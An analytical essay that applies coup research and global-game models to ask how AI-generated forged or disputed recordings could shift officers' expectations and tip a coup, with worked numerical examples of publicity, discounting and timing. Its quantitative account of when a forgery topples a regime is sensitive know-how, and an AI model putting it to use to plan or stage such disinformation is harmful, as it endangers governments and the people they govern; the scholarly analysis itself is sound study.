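# How AI-generated information shocks could tip elite coordination during power struggles

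## Why coups depend on what elites expect of one another

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove the people who hold executive power. Coups usually end within hours or days, and the officers and officials involved have to choose a side while knowing very little about what others are choosing. Generative AI lets almost anyone produce a passable recording of a general announcing a takeover or a president resigning, and it gives everyone a reason to doubt real recordings. Whether either effect could change who ends up in power depends on how coups succeed and fail, which political scientists have long debated.

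### What counts as a coup, and who decides it

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared fourteen earlier studies and found little agreement on who can carry out a coup or by what means. Their definition, now a standard one, requires that the attempt target the chief executive, come from inside the state (from soldiers or civilian officials), and be both illegal and open. A revolt by Nepalese police over bad food rations was therefore a mutiny rather than a coup, because nobody challenged the prime minister. Plots and rumours do not count either, partly because governments have a motive to invent them to justify repression. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a cutoff that Powell and Thyne call somewhat arbitrary.

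A self-coup is an illegal attempt by a lawful leader to stay in power or escape the legal limits on that power. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 incidents that did not fully meet the criteria. It distinguishes these sudden moves from slower takeovers, in which an incumbent gathers power through a series of half-legal steps. In a self-coup, the leader starts out in control of the army's chain of command and the state broadcaster, so officers, judges and legislators have to decide whether to keep obeying.

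Elites here are the commanders, ministers, legislators, judges and security chiefs whose support or refusal decides a struggle for power. In ordinary coups, most of them are in the military. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found in *Coup leaders* that soldiers lead most coups and civilians only a small number. Even a coup started by a civilian tends to be decided by the military. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 that failed, according to Powell and Thyne, because he could not win support throughout the military.

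An information shock is a sudden message or dispute, true or false, that changes what many elites believe within hours or days. Historian Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) describes a true one, on which the outcome of the German officers' plot of 20 July 1944 depended. In the early afternoon, nobody in Berlin could be sure whether Hitler had survived the bomb, and the conspirators swayed many officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the plot. Late in the afternoon, Goebbels announced over the radio that Hitler was alive, and even supporters of the plot began to desert. The announcement changed what officers expected other officers to do, even though it added no troops to either side.

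### Battles, elections and coordination

*Seizing Power*, a 2014 book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, draws on 300 hours of interviews and a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. It sets out three ways of explaining why some attempts succeed and others fail.

One approach, taken in Edward Luttwak's well-known handbook on coups, treats a coup as a battle won by the side with more force, better intelligence and greater speed. Singh objects that the two sides belong to the same army and want to govern the country afterwards, so they hold back. When one side begins to lose, it mostly surrenders or runs. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* recounts that officers told Singh they would not sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause.

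Singh also rejects the view that a coup works like an election, won by the side with more support among the public or the officers. Most of the Ghanaian officers in the interviews said that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. In a 2014 article for the political-science blog The Monkey Cage, now hosted by Good Authority, Singh added that conspirators gave hardly any thought to how the population would react, and that coups were no less likely to succeed against democracies or against governments presiding over fast economic growth. Singh concedes that the evidence on success rates is indirect, because no one has continuous polling for every country since 1950 and growth is a rough stand-in for popularity.

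Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. In a passage from the book quoted in a Good Authority review, Singh writes that "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". An officer may dislike the plotters, and even suspect that they are the weaker side, but will still join them if most other officers seem about to.

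How much a forgery can affect a coup depends on which of these accounts is right. If coups are like battles, a fake recording might misdirect a column of tanks but could do little else. If they are like elections, a forgery has to change what people want, which normally takes longer than a coup lasts. If they are coordination games, a forged message can change the result without altering anyone's loyalties or moving any troops, as long as it changes, for a few hours, what officers expect of each other.

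Orbach wonders whether Singh's conclusions describe coups in general or only Ghanaian ones, since seven of the eight cases that the book studies in detail come from Ghana. Anderson (2016) makes a related point in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, arguing that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one where a coup breaks completely with what people regard as legitimate, such as Chile in 1973.

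Orbach mainly objects that Singh dismisses ideology. In 1944 both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, so no assurance of universal support sounded credible. This objection seems less damaging than Orbach thinks, because the ideology worked through expectations: a general with no love for Hitler still had to reckon with troops who felt otherwise. Orbach's Japanese case is a stronger objection. In February 1936 junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers had begun to think that the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and support for it collapsed. Each general knew that the others would obey, which fits Singh's account. But many of them also believed that the emperor was divine and would have obeyed even if the others had not. We cannot separate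 these two motives in this episode, and a theory based only on expectations omits the belief in the emperor's divinity.

### "Making a fact" and the broadcasting station

If officers back whichever side they expect to win, the plotters' main task is to look like the likely winners. Singh calls this "making a fact", which means convincing others that success is already assured. In a line reprinted by the Kellogg Institute, Singh sums up the plotters' message as "We've already won." In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) describes the tactic as a bluff. The plotters persuade senior officers that most of the army has already defected, and officers who don't want to end up on the losing side or start a civil war then join, so a claim that was false when the plotters made it may be true an hour later.

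This explains why plotters have long tried to seize the radio or television station early, often before targets of more obvious military value. Singh told the news outlet GZERO Media, in *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, that the broadcast is really for other soldiers, not for winning over the public, as is usually assumed. It reaches every unit at the same moment, and each commander who hears it knows that the rest have heard it too. Holding the station also keeps the government from answering, and is itself some evidence that the government has lost control of the capital.

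Who speaks also matters. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, a 2016 radio interview, Singh pointed out that a general who appears in person is taking a serious risk, so viewers infer that the general expects to succeed. A personal appearance can help a government in the same way. In 1981, King Juan Carlos of Spain went on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it.

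The Turkish coup attempt of July 2016 is a difficult case for Singh's theory. Soldiers took over the state broadcaster and had a newsreader deliver their statement, but they failed to shut down CNN Türk in time, and President Erdoğan appeared on it through an aide's phone. Singh argues that the attempt failed as his theory would predict, because the statement was anonymous and a rival channel stayed on air. Orbach argues that the rebels did just what Singh would have recommended and that it did not help, because no one can monopolise information in a country with so many channels. Singh's explanation is plausible, but if every broadcast that fails is judged afterwards to have been a bad one, nothing could count against his theory. Beth Rabinowitz, in her Strategy Bridge review, has a similar worry about Ghana in 1967, where plotters gained control of the messaging but loyal mid-level officers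 still arrested them.

Recent attempts suggest that the station still matters but that holding it is not enough. In Benin on 7 December 2025, soldiers calling themselves the Military Committee for Refoundation announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Later that day, the interior minister replied in a Facebook video that the armed forces had stayed loyal and foiled the attempt (Fouda, 2025, *Benin interior minister says military coup attempt foiled by loyalist troops*). In Niger on 29 August 2026, as mutineers clashed with the presidential guard, soldiers of one side or the other blocked access to the presidential palace and national television, and the channel Télé Sahel went off air for just over an hour (Ehigiator, 2026, *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*). When state television came back, it carried a statement from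 the ruling junta's defence minister. Powell and Thyne tentatively coded the episode as a coup attempt, but it was also in large part a battle. AP (2026) reported hours of fighting, dozens of soldiers killed or arrested, and air and ground support for the junta from Russia's Africa Corps. Expectations are one part of what decides a coup, and how much they matter surely varies from case to case.

### Two officers

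A small example shows how expectations can decide whether a coup succeeds. Suppose that a coup will succeed only if two officers, A and B, both join it. An officer gains *b* by joining a successful coup, loses *k* by joining a failed one, and gets zero by staying out. The loss *k* might stand for prison or worse. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) use the same payoffs in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, in a model with many participants.

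| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | A gets *b*, B gets *b* | A gets −*k*, B gets 0 |
| **A stays out** | A gets 0, B gets −*k* | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimation, that the coup will succeed if A joins. With only two officers that is simply the chance that B joins. Joining then brings A an average of *pb* − (1 − *p*)*k*, and A should join only if this is more than zero. Rearranging gives the condition

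*p* > *k*/(*b* + *k*).

If the gain and the loss are equal (*b* = *k*), the threshold is one half, so A joins if success looks more likely than not. If the gain is three times the loss, A joins if the chance of success looks higher than one quarter. If the loss is four times the gain, A needs to be more than 80 percent sure of success. This last case seems closer to that of an officer who faces execution for treason.

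Two outcomes are stable. If both officers join, each gets *b*, and an officer who backed out alone would get zero. If neither joins, each gets zero, and an officer who joined alone would lose *k*. In both cases, neither officer wants to change course alone. (There is also a balance in which each officer joins with probability *k*/(*b* + *k*), but the slightest shift in expectations upsets it.) The officers, payoffs and weapons are the same in both stable outcomes, so which one comes about depends on what A and B expect of each other.

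So a message can matter even if it changes only what officers expect of one another. If *b* = *k* = 10 and A puts the chance of B joining at 40 percent, joining is worth 4 − 6 = −2 on average, and A stays out. If news raises that estimate to 60 percent, joining is worth 6 − 4 = +2 on average, and A joins. An officer who started at 5 or 95 percent would need far stronger news to switch.

The example leaves out whether the officers approve of the coup. Singh uses a slightly different game, called the battle of the sexes, in which the two players prefer different outcomes but each would rather match the other than clash. In this game, an officer who supports the government will still abandon it if they expect everyone else to. Baker and colleagues' version has many participants, each with a slightly different estimate of the government's strength, and it often has only one stable outcome, while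 the two-officer game has two.

### Knowing that the others know

The news in the example changed A's estimate of B only because A thought B had heard it or soon would. A private signal is information that one person receives without knowing what the others have seen, while a public signal is information that everyone receives and knows the others have received. It can create common knowledge, in which everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

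De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people grasp the difference between common knowledge and knowledge that each person holds privately. In one set of videos, two security guards see someone spill coffee. In the public version they are in plain view of each other, while in the private version each watches from behind a bookshelf, unaware of the other. Both guards always know about the spill, but only in the public version can either count on the other to know that they both know. The researchers then asked whether an eighteen-link chain of "she knows that he knows", too long for anyone to hold in mind, would be justified. Of the participants who judged a public event, 89.5 percent agreed that it would, compared with 17.5 percent of those who judged a private event.

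People evidently infer the whole chain from seeing that an event is public, rather than working through it link by link. The 17.5 percent also matters because the right answer was zero, so some people treat what they have seen privately as if everyone had seen it. An officer who watches a clip alone on a phone might make the same mistake and assume that the whole garrison has seen it, though no one has tested this on officers during a coup.

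A broadcast lets officers know that others have heard the same message, and Singh has argued that social media is less able to do this. In a *Foreign Policy* interview reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh discussed Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader who had tweeted a call for the army to rise against Nicolás Maduro. A unit commander who saw the tweet could not tell how many other commanders had seen it, and had reason to think that few had, since following Guaidó's account would have marked an officer as a traitor. Singh estimated for GZERO Media that a viral tweet reaches about 2 percent of a population over five days. These remarks are several years old, and in 2016 Singh was already saying that the question was unsettled. The more a platform reaches everyone at once and lets them see that others have received the same message,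 the more it can serve the role that radio did in coups.

### Forged signals and disputed signals

Lying during a coup is nothing new, and "making a fact" usually involves some. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters' opponents did it best. By Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, Boris Yeltsin's camp had much less force than the junta but spread the story that soldiers were leaving the junta in great numbers. The junta's leaders lost confidence that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament. In cases like this, real people make false claims under their own names and take the consequences if they lose. A forged signal, by contrast, is fabricated audio, video, images or text that purports to show a real event, order or statement. It can show a general making an announcement that the general never made. A real announcement is worth believing because the general takes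 a risk by making it, and the forgery imitates that commitment without anyone having taken the risk.

A disputed signal is evidence whose authenticity elites disagree about. Many disputed signals are genuine. For example, a president in hiding might release a real video to prove that the government still stands, and the plotters might call it AI-generated. A forgery is not a disputed signal as long as everyone believes it is real.

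The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Plotters can benefit this way, as in the case of the president's video, and so can an incumbent who wants to dismiss a real recording of an unlawful order. Governments used a similar tactic before deepfakes were common. When soldiers in Burundi announced a coup over private radio in 2015, the presidency called the announcement a "fake declaration" in a statement quoted in Arsenal for Democracy's *Burundi*. This differs from the liar's dividend because the presidency admitted in the same statement that soldiers had read the announcement out. It was denying that the coup had succeeded, not that the evidence was real.

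In the two-officer game, a dispute over whether a recording is genuine can stop the officers from acting together even if it convinces neither of them. A may be sure the recording is genuine and still stay out, because A cannot tell whether B believes it. The best-known measurements of the liar's dividend do not cover this situation. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno 2025) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, which found that politicians can win back support after a scandal by falsely calling the story fake. An earlier version of the paper reports that the tactic worked against written reports and largely failed against video. Participants judged a politician for themselves and did not have to guess what anyone else would conclude.

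## The coordination model and what a forged signal does in it

The two-officer game has two stable outcomes and gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. If any change of mood can move the officers from one outcome to the other, so can any message, and the game cannot be used to predict what a forgery will do. In the 1990s economists addressed this problem by dropping the assumption that everyone knows exactly how strong the government is. A global game is a coordination game in which each player has a slightly different, imprecise reading of the facts, which often leaves only one stable outcome. Analysts can then calculate how far a false message moves that outcome.

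### How a little doubt settles the matter

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the idea in 1993 with an investment game, which is the starting point for Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000). Two players each decide whether to invest. Investing pays *r* if the other player also invests and *r* − 1 if not. Staying out pays zero. If both players know *r*, they both invest when it is above 1 and both stay out when it is below 0. When *r* is between 0 and 1, "both invest" and "neither invests" are each stable, as in the two-officer game.

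Now suppose that each player sees *r* with a small error of their own. A player whose reading is below 0 expects to lose money even if the other invests, and so stays out. For a player whose reading is just above 0, the other's reading is about as likely to be lower as higher, so the other has roughly an even chance of staying out. Investing would then return about 0 − ½ on average, so this player stays out too. This slightly raises the cutoff below which players stay out, and the same reasoning applies to a player just above the new cutoff. A similar argument lowers the cutoff above which players invest, starting from 1, where they invest whatever the other does. The two cutoffs meet at ½, so each player invests if their reading is above ½ and stays out if it is below. The result holds however small the errors are, as long as they exist.

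In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Morris and Shin (1998) applied this reasoning to speculators deciding whether to bet against a currency that a government has promised to defend. They divided the possible states of the economy into three zones. In the worst, the government gives up its defense even if nobody attacks, and in the best, an attack is not worth making. In the middle zone, which they called "ripe for attack", the currency survives if speculators expect it to and collapses if they don't. But if each speculator observes the economy with a small private error, there is a single critical state below which the currency falls and above which it holds. They concluded that an attack can start even when every speculator knows that the economy is sound, because each may be unsure what the others know.

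### From two players to a regime

Baker and colleagues set out the coup version in full. In it, regime strength (θ) is the share of elites who must defect before the government falls. If θ is 0.65, the government falls once 65 percent of them join the coup. If θ is zero or less, the regime collapses even if nobody joins, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone does.

Nobody sees θ directly. The elites start with a shared belief, or prior, that θ follows a bell curve with mean *z* and variance 1. Each then gets a private reading *x*, which equals θ plus a random error with standard deviation σ. A commander's reading might come from the mood in the officers' mess or a conversation with a minister. The payoffs are *b*, −*k* and zero, as in the two-officer game.

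A low reading suggests a weak regime, so elites join if their reading is below some cutoff *x*\* and otherwise stay out. Two conditions determine the cutoff.

One concerns the regime. Let Φ(*t*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*. When the true strength is θ, the share of elites with readings below the cutoff, who therefore join, is

*A*(θ) = Φ((*x*\* − θ)/σ).

The regime falls if *A*(θ) is at least θ. A stronger regime attracts fewer defectors and also needs more of them, so there is exactly one critical strength θ\* at which the share joining equals the share required. Weaker regimes fall and stronger ones survive. Let *q* be the inverse of Φ, so that *q*(0.5) = 0 and *q*(0.84) is about 1. Setting *A*(θ\*) = θ\* and rearranging gives

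*x*\* = θ\* + σ*q*(θ\*).

The other condition concerns the elite whose reading falls exactly at the cutoff, and who must be indifferent between joining and staying out. From the two-officer game, that happens when the chance of success is *k*/(*b* + *k*). To work out that chance, the elite combines the prior with the reading. The result is a bell curve for θ with mean (σ²*z* + *x*)/(1 + σ²) and variance σ²/(1 + σ²). If σ = 1, the mean is simply halfway between *z* and *x*. Noisier readings pull it towards *z*. The coup succeeds if θ is at or below θ\*, and the chance of that, for someone whose reading is *x*\*, works out as

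Φ([σ(θ\* − *z*) − *q*(θ\*)]/√(1 + σ²)).

Setting this equal to *k*/(*b* + *k*), applying *q* to both sides and multiplying through gives the equation for the critical strength:

σ(θ\* − *z*) − *q*(θ\*) = √(1 + σ²) · *q*(*k*/(*b* + *k*)).

A forged announcement enters this equation through *z*. It changes only the elites' shared beliefs about the regime's strength, leaving the regime's true strength and the elites' private readings and payoffs unchanged. When the equation has a single solution, lowering *z* raises θ\*, so some regimes that would have survived now fall.

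### When there is only one outcome

The equation has a single solution for every *z* as long as σ is below √(2π), or about 2.51. If we write *y* for *q*(θ\*), so that θ\* = Φ(*y*), and move every term without *y* to the right, the left side is σΦ(*y*) − *y*. Its slope is σ times the height of the bell curve at *y*, minus 1. The bell curve is never higher than 1/√(2π), about 0.40, so if σ is below √(2π), the left side always falls as *y* rises and can equal the right side at only one value of *y*.

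Above that limit, the left side rises over part of its range and can cross the same level three times. With *b* = *k*, *z* = 0.5 and σ = 4, for example, the solutions are about 0.03, 0.50 and 0.97. The middle one is unstable, like the balance of probabilities in the two-officer game. Of the other two, one has almost no regime falling, and the other has almost every regime that could fall doing so. More noise brings back the indeterminacy because elites with very unreliable readings ignore them and rely on the prior, which they all share. They then hold nearly the same beliefs again and have to guess what everyone else will do.

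At the opposite extreme, as σ approaches zero, the terms containing σ and *z* vanish. That leaves −*q*(θ\*) = *q*(*k*/(*b* + *k*)), so θ\* tends to *b*/(*b* + *k*). Morris and Shin's survey gives an intuition for this result. An elite at the cutoff doesn't know how their reading ranks among everyone's, so every share of others joining, from none to all, seems equally likely. The chance that the share reaches θ is then 1 − θ. Joining is worthwhile if that chance exceeds *k*/(*b* + *k*), which means that θ must be below *b*/(*b* + *k*).

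The shared belief *z* does not appear in this limit. If every elite had an almost perfect private reading of the regime's strength, and the prior stayed as vague as before, a forgery that everyone believed would change nothing. Forgeries work in this model because elites are unsure of the regime's strength, and the shared belief has more influence when their private readings are noisier.

### A forged announcement, worked through

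Suppose *b* = *k* and σ = 1, a noise level close to the one Baker and colleagues estimate from coup data. The right side of the equation is then zero, because *q*(½) = 0, and the equation becomes θ\* = Φ(θ\* − *z*). Suppose also that the regime's true strength is 0.65, so 65 percent of elites have to join for it to fall.

Suppose the elites begin with a shared mean of *z* = 0.5. Then θ\* and the cutoff are both 0.50. The 44 percent of elites with readings below the cutoff join, the rest stay out, and the regime survives.

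Now suppose that a forged recording circulates that appears to show a senior commander defecting to the plotters. Everyone believes it, and it moves the shared mean to zero. The critical strength rises to about 0.78 and 82 percent join, so the regime falls even though its own strength has not changed.

Suppose instead that the elites are suspicious and discount the recording, meaning they give it less weight because it may be false or its sender may have a motive to deceive. If they give it a fifth of its face value, the shared mean moves only to 0.4. The critical strength rises to about 0.57, 53 percent of the elites join, and the regime survives.

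| | Shared mean *z* | Critical strength θ\* | Cutoff *x*\* | Share joining | Regime of strength 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No forgery** | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 44% | Survives |
| **Forgery believed** | 0 | 0.78 | 1.57 | 82% | Falls |
| **Forgery discounted** | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 53% | Survives |

Suppose one commander's private reading of θ is 0.60. Without the forgery, the commander's best estimate of θ is 0.55, halfway between that reading and the shared mean. The commander puts the chance of success at 47 percent and stays out. After the forgery, the estimate drops to 0.30. The commander also knows that other elites have become more willing to join, so the regime would now fall at any strength up to 0.78. The commander now puts the chance of success at 75 percent and joins.

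Part of that change comes from the commander thinking less of the regime, and part from the commander expecting others to do the same. To separate the two, suppose that every elite sees and believes the recording but thinks nobody else has seen it. The cutoff then rises only to 1.00 and 64 percent join, just short of the 65 percent needed, so the regime survives. If every elite instead thinks that the others have seen it too, but that each of them believes no one else has, 74 percent join and the regime falls. Another layer of belief about what others have seen raises the share to 78 percent, and full common knowledge raises it to the 82 percent in the table.

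Morris and Shin call this amplification the publicity multiplier. It is the ratio of a public signal's full effect on the cutoff to the effect it would have if people used it only to revise their own estimates of the facts. In the example the multiplier is a little over two, since the forgery moves the cutoff by 1.07 and its content alone would move it by 0.50. Morris and Shin use the multiplier to explain why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements that state the obvious. Traders who care how other traders will respond are right to react to more than the content.

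The discounted forgery fails, but more than half of the elites still join the coup, and each of them suffers the loss *k*. This is a coordination error, in which many people join an attempt that fails or few join one that succeeds. Even if the government survives, a forgery could leave many officers exposed as disloyal.

### How much the numbers prove

The example deliberately uses a regime whose survival depends on the forgery. Its true strength of 0.65 lies between the old critical strength of 0.50 and the new one of 0.78, and only regimes in that band survive without the forgery and fall with it. If regimes are distributed as the original prior assumes, about 11 percent of them lie in the band, so the believed forgery raises the coup's chance of success from 50 to about 61 percent. For the discounted forgery, the band is much narrower and holds fewer than 3 percent of regimes. These shares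 seem better guides to the size of the effect than the jump from 44 to 82 percent, which describes a believed forgery's effect on a regime that was already vulnerable.

For the regime in the example, the tipping point is a shared mean of about 0.26. If elites discount in simple proportion, as above, they would have to give the recording almost half of its face value for the government to fall. The model does not explain what determines that weight. Morris and Shin's survey partly addresses this with a version of the investment game in which players can talk before they choose. If each player gains a little whenever the other invests, whatever it chooses itself, each has a reason to encourage investment even when planning to stay out, so honest announcements cannot be stable. Plotters have the same incentive because they want others to join whatever the truth is. Elites should therefore give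 little weight to the plotters' own claims, and a forgery escapes this discount only if it seems to come from somebody else.

The payoffs matter at least as much as the weight. If the loss is four times the gain instead of equal to it, the same fully believed forgery raises the critical strength only from about 0.05 to 0.15. The share joining rises from 1 percent to 6 percent, and the regime is never in danger.

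That is a strong reason for calm only if staying out is as safe as the model assumes. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that it is not, because the winners purge the losers, which pushes fence-sitters to act early. If an elite who stays out of a successful coup loses an amount *d*, joining is the better choice when the chance of success is above *k*/(*b* + *d* + *k*). With *k* four times *b*, the threshold is 80 percent when *d* is zero and 50 percent when *d* is three times *b*. Fear of a purge can thus cancel out fear of government punishment and return the elites to the situation in the worked example. How far a forgery could move them depends on which fear is greater, and that must differ a good deal between countries.

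For convenience, the example also holds the prior's variance fixed at 1, so the forgery changes where the shared belief is centred but not how firmly the elites hold it. This is unrealistic. If a believed recording moved the mean to zero and halved the variance, the critical strength would rise to about 0.97 and 99 percent of elites would join. If it moved the mean to zero but doubled the variance, only 61 percent would join and the regime would survive. Ordinary noisy news always makes a bell-curve belief narrower, but a recording that is either genuine or worthless can leave people less certain than before.

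Firmer shared beliefs can also bring back the multiple possible outcomes that the global game was meant to rule out. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) gives the general condition for a single outcome, which in the notation used here is that σ must not exceed the prior's variance times √(2π). With σ = 1, a single outcome is no longer guaranteed once the variance drops below about 0.40. A dramatic announcement that everyone believed could therefore make either outcome possible, depending on what happens next, rather than just move the critical strength.

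### Regimes that have already survived an attempt

The models so far consider a single coup attempt with no history behind it. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) adds earlier attempts. As in the models above, officers want to join a coup only if others join as well. If the regime has survived earlier attempts, it is common knowledge that it is relatively strong. Officers may then refrain from rebelling however dissatisfied they become, because each expects that no one else will rebel. Little uses this to explain why new regimes are prone to coups. The model also has stable outcomes in which attempts happen later. Among regimes that have survived their early turmoil, conditions that should predict coup attempts can have an ambiguous effect.

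Angeletos and colleagues analyze a closely related mechanism. In the first period, elites behave exactly as in the one-shot game, and the regime falls if its strength is at or below the critical value. If it survives, everyone knows that its strength is above that value, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. From then on, no elite would join without expecting others to, however weak the regime looks from their private information, so "nobody joins" is always a stable outcome. A new attempt becomes possible only when something changes, such as when elites receive better private information.

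In the worked example, suppose the regime has already survived one attempt when the critical strength was 0.50, so everyone knows θ is above 0.50, and the elites have learned nothing else since. The forgery that brought down the untested regime, by moving the shared mean from 0.5 to zero, now has no effect, because no cutoff exists at which joining would be worthwhile. The mean would have to fall to roughly −1.6 before an attempt became possible, compared with 0.26 for the untested regime. Even then, it would still be a stable outcome for nobody to join.

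This protection has limits. When Angeletos and colleagues add public news to their model, sufficiently bad news can move a regime from a phase in which no attack can happen to one in which an attack can happen but need not. When they also let the regime's strength vary over time, a bad enough visible shock makes some elites willing to attack whatever the others do, even if the regime has survived before. A regime's survival of a coup last year deters officers only if they think it is about as strong now as it was then. A report that the presidential guard has since changed sides, whether true or false, could undermine that belief.

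### Unequal players, sequence and networks

The model counts every elite equally, but elites do not matter equally in a coup. Capozza argues that influence comes from arms, command and proximity, and that adding people without these achieves nothing. The commander of a tank battalion near the palace may matter more than fifty colonels in the provinces. In that case the share of elites who join is the wrong measure. A forgery could fool most of the officer corps and still fail because it did not fool three particular people, or succeed by fooling only those three. Morris and Shin's survey mentions a related result from a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones. Even when everyone's information is very precise, the outcome depends on whether the large trader or the small ones are better informed, so no single formula like *b*/(*b* + *k*) covers every case.

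If each member of a very large crowd of elites has a 53 percent chance of joining, about 53 percent will join, but with only twenty commanders the share can vary by chance. If each commander used the cutoffs in the table and their readings were independent, the chance that at least 13 of the 20 joined would be about 5 percent with no forgery, 20 percent with the discounted forgery and 98 percent with the believed one. The discounted forgery would therefore quadruple the risk to the regime, even though it could never topple the regime in the large-crowd version.

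Those who don't join a challenge to the regime can also affect its outcome. Tyson and Smith (2016), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, model two groups: opponents, who can attack the regime, and adherents, who can support it, making it harder to overthrow. Regime strength, θ, then depends on what adherents expect of one another instead of being fixed in advance. A forgery that persuades adherents that others have given up could therefore be more powerful, because it would lower θ itself as well as beliefs about it. It could also backfire if it alarms adherents into supporting the regime sooner and in greater numbers.

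The government can also act, and elites will interpret what it does. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) uses the same cutoff logic and lets a ruler take a costly, visible step to deter an attack, such as putting more police on the streets. Naive observers see only that attacking has become more dangerous, while sophisticated ones also consider why the ruler felt the need to act and may take a heavy response as a sign of fear. Similarly, a government that responds to a forged announcement by sending large numbers of troops into the capital may deter some officers but convince others that the announcement was partly true.

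A real coup unfolds over time, whereas in the basic model everyone decides at once and nobody can change their mind. Units still waiting can see which others have moved and treat those moves as evidence. A false message that brings out a few early defectors could therefore have effects that outlast it, because the defections themselves are real. But waiting also gives people time to telephone a colleague or hear a denial, as officers in Berlin did on 20 July 1944. The one-shot model includes neither early movers nor late corrections, so it cannot be used to determine which effect is stronger.

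The model also has no networks. Private readings are independent of one another, and a public signal reaches everyone at once. In practice, officers who trained together or served in the same regiment hear the same rumours, so their errors are correlated, and ten of their readings may carry no more information than one. A recording forwarded between group chats is neither fully public nor fully private, because some officers will have seen it, some will know that others have, and few will know how far it has spread. This could make a forgery much less effective. In the worked example, even a recording that every elite believed failed to bring down the regime when each thought they alone had seen it.

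## The case that a forged announcement can tip a coup

The argument that a forged announcement could decide a coup rests on the announcement being public. An officer who only half believes a recording may still act on it if others seem likely to. The forgery also has to remain credible only until enough people have done something they cannot take back.

### How long a forgery has to last

The one-shot model leaves out time, but a small change to it shows how much a correction can undo. In the believed-forgery case, suppose the regime has strength 0.65 and some elites must choose a side before the government proves to everyone that the recording is fake. The remaining elites return to their original view of the regime, but they know how many colleagues chose while they still believed the recording. If those who joined the coup early cannot back out, the regime falls once about 35 percent of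 elites have chosen before the correction.

Nearly two thirds of the elites in this version know the recording is fake when they choose. Yet 56 percent of them join, compared with 44 percent when there is no forgery, because they expect their deceived colleagues to have joined already. If only 20 percent choose before the correction, the critical strength reaches just 0.60 and the regime survives.

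All this depends on early joiners being unable to back out. An officer who has arrested a superior probably can't. One who has only kept his battalion in its barracks can later claim he was loyal throughout, and much fence-sitting is like this. On 20 July 1944 the plotters' assurances held up for only an afternoon, which was too short. In Moscow in 1991 the stories of mass defection had to hold up only until the junta called off its attack on parliament.

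### Why elites "overreact" to public events

Citizens deciding whether to protest face much the same problem as officers deciding whether to join a coup, since each wants to act only if enough others do. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson, 2014) connects the two problems. Citizens and elites face the same leadership, and a leadership vulnerable to protest is likely to be vulnerable to a coup as well. Each citizen knows a little about the leadership's strength and protests if it seems weak. Turnout therefore combines many people's private knowledge into something every elite can see and knows the others can see. This can help plotters coordinate even if the protesters do nothing else for them.

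Elites in this model "overreact" to protest, meaning they respond more strongly than its information about the leadership alone would justify. This is not a mistake on their part, because the publicity multiplier applies to protests as well as announcements.

The model implies that protests should help plotters more where the media are free, because free media make a protest more public. In Casper and Tyson's data, protests do have a larger effect on coups in those countries. This supports the idea that publicity matters, though countries with free media differ from others in many ways. Protests also do more than spread information. Johnson and Thyne argue in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* that, besides easing coordination among plotters, protests make a regime look illegitimate and make foreign governments less likely to punish coup leaders.

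Only part of this carries over to forgeries. A forged announcement can be as public as a protest, but it contains no private knowledge gathered from thousands of people who took a risk. Publicity also adds nothing if everyone knows that a recording is worthless and knows that the others know it. The argument that forgeries can tip a coup therefore depends on their having at least a little credibility, which publicity can then amplify.

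A forgery that spreads through social media may also lack the publicity. *Global Games* and its successors assume a signal that reaches everyone. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on why people do not revolt against capitalism, argues that personalised feeds remove such signals by showing each person different content. That argument concerns mass revolt, and it seems weaker for a few hundred officers who can telephone one another. Some forgeries become public anyway. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025) records 13 million views for a fake news report, which President Macron then denounced. A president's denial tells everyone that the story is false as well as that everyone has heard it.

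### When the regime's supporters are guessing too

Casper and Tyson's elites ask how weak the leadership is. In Tyson and Smith's model of opponents and adherents, the answer depends partly on the adherents, and the regime survives if

*c* + λ*E* > *R*,

where *c* is its underlying capacity, *E* is the share of adherents who support it, *R* is the share of opponents who rebel, and λ is the weight of the adherents relative to the opponents. Adherents want to have been loyal to a regime that survives, but not to one that falls. No one sees what anyone else is doing.

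An opponent who sees bad public news now also has reason to think that adherents consider the regime weak and may desert it, which would reduce the number of rebels needed. Adherents reason the same way about opponents and one another, so each group's expectations reinforce the other's.

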